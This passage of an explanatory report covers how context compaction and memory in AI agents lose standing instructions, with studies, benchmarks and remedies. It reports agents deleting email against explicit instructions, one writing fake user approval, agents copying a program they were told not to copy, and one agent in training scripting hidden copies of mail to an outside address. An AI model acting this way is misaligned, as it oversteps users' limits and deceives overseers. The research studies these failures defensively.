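Tirmazi and colleagues give a more practical case. An agent lists the outside software packages that a program uses, and the user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list of flawed packages might name only one, which could be any package. To guarantee a right answer, a summary must therefore identify every package the program uses, which takes roughly as much space as the agent's original list.

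### The size of a Bloom filter

A compactor that is allowed some errors can save a lot of space. For example, a Bloom filter, invented in 1970, is a compact record of which items belong to a set. It starts as a row of bits, all 0. To add an item, software runs it through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the software looks up the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never added. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but the filter can be wrong because other items may have set the same bits.

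For N items and a rate ε of accepted outsiders, a Bloom filter needs about

1.44 × N × log₂(1/ε) bits

With 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 143,000 bits (18 kilobytes). The length of the items doesn't affect the size. Without the factor of 1.44, the formula gives the theoretical minimum for a record that never misses a member, which here is about 12.5 kilobytes.

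### Anthropic's endpoint and 15,000 web addresses

Because the best possible size is known, Tirmazi and colleagues could measure how far a commercial compactor falls short of it. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's server compact them. In the prompt, they told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list, and that it could use any representation. They then asked 200 of these questions, half of them about addresses that were on the list, and ran the whole test three times.

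| Run | Outsiders accepted | Members missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Second | 28% | 79% | 53.5% |
| Third | 48% | 63% | 55.5% |
| Full list left in the context | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Random guessing would give a 50% error rate. The last row shows that the model could answer these questions when it had the list, so the summary caused the errors.

The summaries were about 1,800 characters long. They described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages, genealogy sites and pages about Montreal hockey, and included a note that many answers would be wrong. A Bloom filter of that size would have been wrong about a third of the time.

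The test is unusually hard for this kind of summary. The non-member addresses came from the same collection as the members, so both groups probably included fake PayPal pages, and describing the general types didn't help tell them apart. The summary would have done better against addresses picked from the whole web. The comparison with a Bloom filter is also a little unfair, because a language model would have to calculate hash functions, and nobody has shown that one can do so reliably without running a program. Tirmazi and colleagues present the test as a snapshot of one endpoint with one model and one prompt.

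Few users will ask an agent about 15,000 arbitrary strings. In most sessions a few facts matter far more than the rest, and a description of the general situation is often what the agent needs to continue. But agents do face smaller versions of the same question, such as whether they have already checked a certain invoice or tried a certain fix. A summary can lose the office's contract number in the same way. Anthropic's guidance describes compaction as poorly suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables.

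An agent with access to files can pass the test more easily by saving the list before compaction and putting the file's path in the summary. It can then answer each question by searching the file for the exact address.

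## What compaction drops, and what prevents it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her email. Tom's Hardware quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent, which ran on the open-source assistant OpenClaw, started deleting email anyway. Yue told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, 2026).

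According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. If the test inbox was too small to fill the context window, that would explain why the trials went well. But one person's account of one session can't establish the cause.

### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation. They gave an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, with tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model compacted it using the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. A script then urged the agent on with phrases such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

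The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In one of those sessions, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. When the script repeated the user's rule in its first message after compaction, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

The 100 sessions come from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they are not independent trials. Five of the summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions that started from those five, and in 28 of the other 75.

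The experiment also has no run that processed the whole inbox without compaction, because the inbox was too long for the model's context window. So the agent might have started deleting at that stage anyway. But the sessions with the repeated rule used the same summaries and inbox, so the drop from 30 to 13 is good evidence that many of the deletions happened because the rule was missing.

The 13 remaining failures show that a model can break a rule it has just read. In one session, the agent itself wrote text resembling the user's approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

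### How many standing instructions survive

Wang and colleagues also built CONPACT, a larger test of the same problem. They wrote 15 standing instructions, such as using metric units or never opening files in a confidential folder. They added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: tool use, research and chat. After compaction, a model judged whether the shortened text still stated the instruction. Its judgments matched a human's on all 50 samples the human checked.

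On average, 17% of the instructions survived across eight compaction methods and the three settings, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small model rates as unimportant. Without those two, the average is about 23%.

The table shows the percentage of instructions that survived with six of the methods. "Pi" is the prompt that OpenClaw uses, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. The histories were 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini and about 100,000 for the rest.

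| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The same model with the same prompt kept nearly every instruction in research sessions and almost none in chats. Each chat history combines more than a hundred separate conversations on loosely related topics. A summariser may well treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force.

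The summaries were also very short. The methods shrank 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average, and most model-written summaries had between 350 and 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were similar in length, and in tool-use sessions of that size the best methods kept about 90% of the instructions. If summaries stay the same length as the history grows, they have less room for each detail.

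Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive compaction. In tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message. Adding "This is an important constraint" to a plain instruction raised survival from 24% to 38%. Repeating an instruction up to ten times also helped, but the benefit had levelled off by thirty repetitions.

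To see how this affects behaviour, the researchers tested six of the instructions with an agent that could reply or call tools freely. The agent did what the instruction required 28% of the time when nobody had given the instruction, and 73% of the time when the instruction was in the full history. After compaction, the rate was 32%, close to the rate without the instruction. When the researchers added the instruction after the summary, the rate rose to 99.7%.

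### Stable scores, missing rules

An agent can lose its rules and still do well on a benchmark. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* by running several models in one harness, OpenCode, and triggering compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, they averaged two or fewer.

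The threshold hardly affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, on PaperBench and ProgramBench. In PaperBench, agents reproduce machine-learning research, and in ProgramBench, they rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. Results on a third benchmark, about training small models, varied too much to support a conclusion.

The PaperBench score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did fall, from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above to 0.38 at 160,000. The number of compactions alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.4's scores did not decline even in runs with 16 or more. Perhaps newer models write better summaries, or were trained more on continuing from them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only a few tasks per benchmark, with two runs for each combination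 of task and settings.

Agents can easily recover from compaction in the benchmarks because the goal stays the same, nobody adds requests, and the agent's work is on disk. An agent that has lost track of its progress can reread its own code.

ProgramBench's rules are harder to recover. The agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules are in the first message, so after compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

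This is slower than repeated independent loss would predict. Losing 0.92 of three rules means that each rule has about a 31% chance of disappearing. If every compaction carried the same risk, the chance of a rule surviving ten of them would be

(1 − 0.92/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.026

and about 2.9 of the three rules would be missing by the tenth summary. The actual figure is a full rule lower.

Differences between models probably explain much of the gap. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. If some models lose most of the rules at once and another usually copies them forward, the average levels off. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they account for more of the later summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore come from the changing mix of models, and a single session may lose rules more slowly than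 the averages rise.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and to check whether the next summary still conveyed them. The summaries conveyed 81% of the constraints according to this model, and 75.5% according to a stricter judge from another company.

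The summaries preserved what the agent should build far better than how it should behave. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a button the user wanted, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of limits on scope, such as leaving a certain file alone. A summariser recording what the agent needs to continue will naturally mention the button. It may omit the restriction on the file because the agent can continue without it, but the agent may then edit that file.

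The 81% from the real sessions and CONPACT's 17% cover different mixes of instructions. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, while CONPACT's 15 instructions include none. In the real sessions, about 64% of the limits on scope and instructions about how to work survived.

The histories and summarisers differ too. CONPACT adds a rule once, at the start of an unrelated history, whereas real users mostly set rules about the work in hand. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints from real software requests, so realistic rules alone evidently don't close the gap. That test used only open-weight models and methods that write no summary, so weaker summarisers may account for much of the rest of the gap.

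Someone using a capable coding agent should therefore expect a result nearer 81% than 17% for constraints in general. But the office's standing instruction, "Delete nothing until I confirm", is of a type that did worse. The 81% figure is also for a single compaction, and a long session may have many.

### From a missing rule to a broken one

Losing a rule does harm only if the agent later has a reason to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested such cases. Each model received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did routine work, and then got a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when the full history was in context, but after the history was compacted into a short summary, they broke it in 30% of trials. In trials without the rule, they did what it would have forbidden 47% of the time.

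The models ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three other models judged 81 of the compacted contexts, and at least two of them found the rule in only 18. The agent broke no rules in those 18 trials, but it did in 40% of the other 63. Keeping the rule clearly helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, since 18 trials is a small sample and the inbox agent deleted email in 2 of 25 sessions where its summary had kept the rule.

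GLM-5.1's good result came from its summaries. In a smaller test on five company rules, it broke them in 7% of trials when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. The length of the history did not cause the violations. GLM-5.1 always obeyed the rule with the full 5,900-token history, broke it in 60% of trials when the summary omitted the rule, and obeyed again when Chen put the rule back.

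Compaction mostly affected an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The models had already learned many of those norms in training, and compaction doesn't alter the weights.

The Tübingen study gives weaker evidence that missing rules lead to violations. Salle and colleagues write that rule-breaking began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when an agent starts to cheat. Their counts support this only for Claude Opus 4.6. The table covers the runs on two ProgramBench tasks in which an agent broke a rule and the researchers searched the log for the moment it happened.

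| Model | Runs with a broken rule | First broken before any compaction | First broken after a summary without that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The last column is weak evidence that omissions led the GPT models to break rules. Their summaries left out most rules nearly every time, so almost any violation would have followed a summary without the rule. To test the link, the researchers took runs with no violation before the first compaction and looked at each rule between one compaction and the next. Agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had left it out (23 of 3,940) and in 0.3% where the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of missing constraints that became relevant again (7 of 24) and 19% of surviving ones (26 of 137). Violations were more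 common in both comparisons when the summary had left the rule out, as expected, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The copying can also cause the omission, since an agent already copying the original program has little reason to write "do not copy" in its summary.

These results are compatible with Chen's, because Chen followed every compaction with a request that the rule forbade, while in the real sessions half of the missing constraints never became relevant again. The danger depends on how often an agent's task gives it occasion to break a missing constraint. For an agent cleaning up an inbox, that happens with every email.

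### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most successful remedy stores standing instructions separately, so the summariser can't leave them out. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small 9-billion-parameter model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction to a list. Software adds this list after the summary at every compaction. The small model has little to read because it skips tool outputs and most of the agent's own text. Even for chats with about 257 user messages, it took at most 13 seconds in total.

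The list kept 90% of instructions in chats, 94% in tool use and 95% in research. On questions with two possible answers, models chose the one that followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone. Asking the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint worked much less well. In chats, it raised the share of instructions that survived from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for a Qwen model.

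These scores don't measure one weakness of the list. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the system adds instructions but never removes them. If a user says "don't delete anything yet" and later "go ahead", the old rule stays on the list, while a summary may omit the permission. The small model could also mistake a one-off request for a lasting rule. Users should be able to see and edit the list, as they can with memory notes in chat assistants.

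Chen's version restores the rule word for word after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens, and in the main experiment violations fell to zero for all seven models. In a test for excessive refusals, three of the models still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed. Rules in the system prompt were just as safe, because the harness didn't compact that prompt. Claude Code's project instructions offer similar protection because the harness reloads them from disk, so a user can write an important rule there before starting a long task.

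Putting the rule back eliminated violations in Chen's main experiment, but the inbox agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Chen's agents had to refuse only one request, while the inbox agent had to hold back throughout a long task as a script repeatedly prompted it to continue. Storing the rule separately keeps it available to the model but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The tools in the inbox experiment carried out every deletion immediately. Requiring the user's approval before each deletion would have prevented all 30 failures.

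### Saving, clearing and checking

Another approach is to save everything. Salle and colleagues had the harness write the full history to a file before each compaction and include the file's location in the summary. PaperBench scores stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The scores don't show whether agents used the file to recover lost rules, but there is reason to doubt that they would. An agent can tell that the office's contract number is missing when it needs the number for a task, but nothing prompts it to search for a lost rule about deletions.

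Clearing old tool outputs also produced PaperBench scores close to those for ordinary summaries. Anthropic has reported a 29% improvement from this method on an internal search test. The method should help preserve standing instructions indirectly, because it leaves the user's messages intact and lets the harness summarise them later.

Other ways of saving space did more harm. Removing the model's earlier thinking before writing the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43. Having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries lowered it by the same amount. Neither change clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model is safe for another.

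Software can also check a summary before the agent uses it. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, Jithin VG and Ditto PS (2026) describe such a check in their company's product. It compares the file paths, identifiers, error messages and numbers in a summary with the original text, and removes any that the original doesn't contain. If a summary written in the background fails the check, the system discards it. The check suits a ten-digit contract number, which software can compare exactly. It protects a rule in ordinary words much less, because a summary can omit the rule without getting any path or number wrong.

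The company tested the whole system on software tasks, using a 27-billion-parameter model with a window of about 49,000 tokens. Compaction raised the share of long sessions in which the model solved its task from 41% to 53%, mainly because a shorter history left more room for reasoning. The gain disappeared under a limit of 60 turns or 45 minutes, since a typical summary took nearly three minutes to write. The test compared the system only with no compaction, so it doesn't show how much the check contributed.

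An agent can also go wrong after an accurate summary. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI published in November 2026. During a training run, an agent was writing a document about health and fitness, and its summary described that task correctly. After compaction, the agent looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts to send hidden copies of outgoing email to an outside address. It reread the original request and noticed the mismatch, but dismissed it as a quirk of the test environment.

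The scripts never ran, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the behaviour. OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same training run. It suspects a link to training data meant to make models resist malicious instructions and has removed one such dataset, though it says this data can't be the only cause. Comparing the agent's next actions with the original request might have helped here, but checking the summary would not have.

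### Models that manage their own context

Some designs leave more of the shortening to the model. Salle and colleagues describe SelfCompact, which lets a model decide when and how to compact. In Context-Folding, the agent opens a separate branch for part of a task and replaces the branch with a summary when that part is finished. An instruction in the main conversation should survive, because only the branch gets shortened. Context-Folding did better than ordinary summarising in its developers' tests, but those tests supplied the long input at the start, so they don't show how well it handles a user who changes the instructions halfway through.

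Some tasks need more detail than any short summary can hold. *Recursive Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab that Salle and colleagues cite, reports that an agent built on GPT-5 that compacted its context scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. For a typical research question, a few passages contain the answer and the agent can safely drop the rest. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on almost every line of the input, so a summary that leaves out many lines will probably lead to a wrong answer.

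Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's alternative keeps the long text out of the model's context by storing it as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect the text, and that code can call the model again on small pieces. To count the complaints in a year of office email, for example, a model could split the text by week, call itself on each week and add up the results in code. No call has to process the whole year, and the model can still return to the original text. Salle and colleagues report that this approach outperformed the compaction agent.

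A recursive model should also be able to recover the contract number, since a line of code can search the stored text for it. But the model's searches may never find the standing instruction, so the harness would still need to put that instruction directly in the model's context.

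## How deployed assistants and agents combine the mechanisms

A harness joins text from several of these mechanisms into one context on every call. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives typical sizes for a short session in which Claude Code fixes a login error. About 7,900 tokens load before the user types anything. By the end, the context has grown to about 22,000 tokens, and the user's two typed requests account for 85 of them.

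### A million-token context, part by part

The table shows an invented example of a longer session. An agent with a million-token context window is on its third day of preparing the imagined office's web shop for the launch, a few hours after its latest compaction. The sizes of the system prompt, instruction files and memory notes come from Anthropic's guide, and the others are assumptions.

| Part, in order | Tokens | Where it comes from |
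|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | The harness's developer |
| Tool descriptions | 10,000 | The developers of the tools |
| Instruction files | 2,120 | The user and the team |
| Memory notes | 680 | Memory summary, written by the model in earlier sessions |
| Compaction summary | 3,000 | Compaction, written by the model earlier in this session |
| Files reloaded after compaction | 20,000 | Retrieval by the harness |
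| Search results and files read since then | 180,000 | Retrieval by the model |
| Messages, tool calls and replies since then | 60,000 | The user and the model |
| Total in use | 280,000 | |
| Free until automatic compaction at 967,000 | 687,000 | |
| Reserve above that point | 33,000 | |

In a real context, each tool result follows the call that produced it, so calls and results alternate. A chat assistant that searches once before answering would instead put the retrieved passages next to the user's question.

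Retrieved text takes up 71% of the space in use. The instruction files and memory notes, where people record their lasting rules and preferences, take up 1%. Pretraining has no row because it produced the model's weights, and in-context learning has none because it is the model's use of all the rows together.

### Prompt caching

An agent resends nearly the same 280,000 tokens with every tool call. Prompt caching keeps the key-value cache for the beginning of the context on the server and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the match must be exact, and a change anywhere forces the server to recompute everything after it. The later keys and values can't be reused because they depend on the tokens before them.

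At Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, and a tenth of that for cached ones, the example context costs 28 cents to read from the cache and $2.80 to process without it. If the harness changed one word at the start of the instruction files, only the 14,200 tokens before it could still be read from the cache, and the next call would cost about $2.67. These figures leave out the separate rate for writing to the cache. Harnesses therefore put the text that changes least at the beginning. Claude Code puts the system prompt and tools first, then the instruction files and memory notes, and finally the conversation.

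Caching also makes it expensive to tidy up old text. Suppose the harness removes a block of 100,000 tokens of old tool output that starts 20,000 tokens into the context. The first 20,000 tokens still match, but the server has to process the remaining 160,000 again:

0.02 × $1 + 0.16 × $10 = $1.62

Leaving the block in place would have cost 28 cents. Each later call costs 10 cents less without it, so removing it saves money only after 14 more calls. This is a good reason to remove old material in batches, as Claude Code does when a session accumulates too many images.

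Adding a correction at the end of the context takes less computation than editing earlier text. When someone changes a file that Claude has already read, Claude Code appends a notice that the file has changed and leaves the old copy in place. The model then has to infer that the old copy is out of date.

The cache expires after five minutes or an hour without a request, depending on the settings and the user's plan. *Claude Code Memory*, a user's notes on the product, reports that Claude Code compacts sessions of more than 200,000 tokens after about 54 idle minutes, just before the hour-long cache expires, so producing the summary takes little compute. But a user who returns after a longer break may find that the model has only a summary of the earlier work. Users can turn off this idle compaction.

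### A coding agent over several days

When a user starts Claude Code, it loads the instruction files, named CLAUDE.md, from the current folder and every folder above it. Anthropic suggests keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. A team can also attach a rule to certain files, and Claude Code adds that rule to the context only when Claude works with one of those files.

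Claude then searches the project, reads what it finds, makes changes and runs tests. As it works, it may save notes about the user's preferences and corrections, the state of the project, and where to find information elsewhere. It doesn't save anything it could learn from the code. Each note has its own file, which is listed in an index. Only the index loads at the start of a session, so Claude will use a note only if the note's line in the index gives it a reason to open the file.

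For a large search, Claude can start a sub-agent, a second model session with its own context. In Anthropic's example, a sub-agent investigates how a program ends idle user sessions. It begins with about 3,800 tokens of prompts, instructions and tool descriptions, reads 6,100 tokens of files, and returns a 420-token report. The main context grows by 500 tokens, including the request, instead of the 6,100 that reading the files directly would have added.

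The sub-agent's report resembles a compaction summary, with the advantage that the sub-agent knows the question before it writes. If the main agent later needs a different detail from the same files, an agent has to read them again. Hand-offs can also lose information, as happened in many of the failed searches in the study of Python projects described earlier. By default, sub-agents can start other sub-agents, up to three levels deep, so a detail may have to pass through several reports to reach the main agent.

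A sub-agent normally starts without the conversation or the main agent's memory notes. Anthropic says that most kinds load the instruction files, but the built-in Explore and Plan agents skip them to save time and money. If those two agents need to follow a project rule, such as ignoring a certain folder, the user has to ask Claude to repeat it in their task.

On the second day, the user can resume the old conversation or start a new one. Resuming sends the whole history again, at full price because the cache expired overnight. A new session starts with the instruction files and the memory index, which may not include enough about unfinished work. It is safer to have Claude keep a progress file in the project, listing what it has done, what failed and what comes next, and to mention it in CLAUDE.md.

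On the third day, Claude Code compacts its context. It then restores the main instruction file and the memory index, but rules attached to particular files and instruction files in subfolders drop out of context until Claude works with a matching file again.

OpenAI's Codex can carry notes from one session to later ones, but this memory is off by default. According to *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), a small model extracts notes from a session once it has been idle for six hours. A second step merges these notes with older ones, and later sessions receive a summary of the result in their system prompt. Waiting avoids saving unfinished work as settled, but a session that starts an hour after the first one ends will have no notes from it. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md, Codex's instruction file, rather than rely on these notes.

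### A personal assistant over several months

ChatGPT has equivalents of most of these parts. Custom instructions, which the user writes, serve the same purpose as an instruction file, and the memory summary serves the same purpose as Claude's notes.

Suppose the office user tells ChatGPT in January that the launch is on 3 May, tells it in March that the date has moved to 17 May, and asks for a reminder email in April. ChatGPT may have the new date in its memory, or it may find the March chat by searching. If it doesn't search, the email depends on what its memory contains. OpenAI acknowledges that individually saved memories tend to go stale, and describes its background process as a way to keep the information fresh. The user can limit mix-ups between work and private life by keeping the office's chats in a project with its own memory.

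OpenAI's help page doesn't say what triggers a search in ChatGPT, how many tokens of remembered text ChatGPT adds to the context, or where it puts them. Without these details, we can't draw up a token budget for ChatGPT like the one for the coding agent.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, carry context between more places. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a Dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser. The user can talk to the same Dot in ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026 (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The company's memory page doesn't mention Dots, so it leaves open whether a Dot keeps its context as notes, full transcripts or files on its cloud computer. Each would fail differently and leave different copies behind.

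### Failures between mechanisms

An outdated note can misdirect a search. For example, a user might ask an assistant to find a venue for a launch that its memory still wrongly dates to 3 May. If the assistant uses its memory to write web searches, as ChatGPT can, it might search for venues free on 3 May. Every page it finds will then be about that date, which makes the date look well supported. Searching again won't help while the same note shapes each query.

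A compaction error can also become a lasting memory. In one session of the inbox experiment, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. That agent kept no lasting notes, but Claude Code keeps notes that Claude writes during the session. After a compaction, Claude has mainly the summary to work from, so it could save "user wants promotional emails deleted", and a later session would start with this as the user's apparent preference. Codex extracts its notes from the saved record of the session, which should prevent the problem if that record still includes the messages from before the compaction.

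A note may be wrong even without compaction. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026), who write for a law firm, imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system infers that the user is no longer allergic, and the mistake affects later recommendations. They point out that European law requires personal information to be accurate, and that California law treats such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile someone.

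Sometimes the store contains the right text but the model does not search for it. Suppose a user asks how much notice the office must give to cancel a supplier's contract. The model answers "30 days", a common term in the contracts it saw in training, but the office's contract requires 60. Nothing in the answer shows that the model didn't check the contract. Because the model has to recognise that it should search, it helps to put an instruction such as "Read the contract before answering questions about a supplier" where every session will load it.

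Anthropic documents several ways for two versions of a rule to coexist in Claude Code. Claude Code loads all the applicable CLAUDE.md files together, and none overrides another, so if a user's personal file and the project's file disagree, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". Two versions can also coexist when someone edits the main file during a session. That session keeps the old version until the user compacts or clears the conversation or restarts the program, while any session opened in the meantime uses the new one.

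Adding one instruction file can also silently stop an agent from reading another. Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, which lets a team share one instruction file between different coding agents, but by default it does so only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one to record a personal preference stops Claude from reading the team's AGENTS.md in their copy of the project.

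### Where to keep the four test items

The contract number should stay in the contract, in a folder that the agent can search for exact words. A memory note or compaction summary needs only the file's location. If the note included the number, a later rewrite could corrupt it, and the office would have to find and replace the old number when there was a new contract. Looking up the file takes one extra tool call, which is worth it for an exact answer.

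The launch date belongs in one shared calendar, with an entry such as "17 May, moved from 3 May on 20 March". The instruction file can tell the agent to check the calendar before it uses any date. Putting the date itself in that file would be a mistake, because sessions already open would still have the old date after a change. Memory notes will probably mention the launch anyway. Claude Code records when Claude wrote each note, which helps the model identify notes that may be out of date, such as one from January.

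A user who wants an agent to follow the instruction "Delete nothing until I confirm" should put it in the main instruction file and also set the harness to ask for approval before any command that deletes files. The file brings the instruction into every session, but Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context and may not follow them strictly. Claude Code checks permission rules when Claude attempts a command, so they work even if the instruction is no longer in the context. The rules have to cover every way of deleting files, because a rule about one delete command may not catch a script that removes them by other means.

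The model needs all twelve worked examples of the shipping notation in full, but only when someone is writing in it. Claude Code's skills suit this well, because a skill is a file of instructions with a one-line description, and the full text loads only when Claude or the user calls for it. After a compaction, Claude Code reloads the skills that the session has used, but it keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each and drops the oldest skills once the total exceeds 25,000. At 200 tokens each, the examples would take up 2,400 tokens, so they should come before any long explanation to stay within the first 5,000. In an assistant without skills, the user can attach the file of examples to the chat, which is more reliable than a search, which might miss some of them.

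### Erasing a note

Deleting a note from Claude Code's memory folder may leave copies of the information elsewhere. Claude Code keeps transcripts for a set period, so the conversation the note came from may still be on disk. A session that loaded the note earlier still has it in its context. If the user or Claude also copied the information into CLAUDE.md, and the team tracks that file with version control, the old text remains in the file's history even after someone deletes the line. Memory files stay until somebody deletes them, even if the transcripts have expired.

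Codex has an optional feature that creates memories from captures of the user's screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that the captures and memories are stored in separate folders, so a user who wants to erase something has to check both.

In ChatGPT, each control covers only part of the system. The table combines OpenAI's help pages on memory and chat retention.

| What the user does | What remains |
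|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | Any saved memory made from it |
| Turns off the use of chat history | The chats and saved memories; details drawn from the chats, for up to 30 days |
| Disconnects an app | Old chats that already used the app's content |
| Archives a chat | The whole chat, including any app content in it |

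It makes sense to delete the sources before the notes, because ChatGPT could recreate a deleted note from a chat that still mentions the same thing.

Loomba and Leong compare saved memories to an ordinary database of personal information, for which companies have the usual duties of access, correction and deletion. But the same information can end up in a model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. Deleting a chat does not undo training that has already used it.

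## Can stored text replace learning in the weights?

An assistant with well-kept files can know as many facts about an office as an employee who has worked there for six months, but the employee has also become better at the job. Continual learning is the term researchers use for a system's improvement from experience after its release. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts both the weights and the harness as places where ability can build up.

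The argument that a model with fixed weights can learn on the job from text alone has four premises:

1. Text can preserve what there is to learn.
2. The system can put the right text in the context when it matters.
3. A model that reads the text does as well as one trained on it.
4. Rereading the text on every call stays affordable.

### Who believes text is enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, makes the best-known objection in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. The models did a passable job but never improved the way his human editors had. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, a method that would not teach anyone to play Charlie Parker.

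Patel acknowledges that models learn within a session. After he has rewritten several paragraphs of a joint essay, the model picks up his style and makes better suggestions, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

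Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He argued that a model can learn from a million tokens of context, which would take a person days or weeks to read. For example, an AI video editor could study Patel's old interviews and past edits, and question his staff. Amodei was not certain, and said Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, which he thought had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

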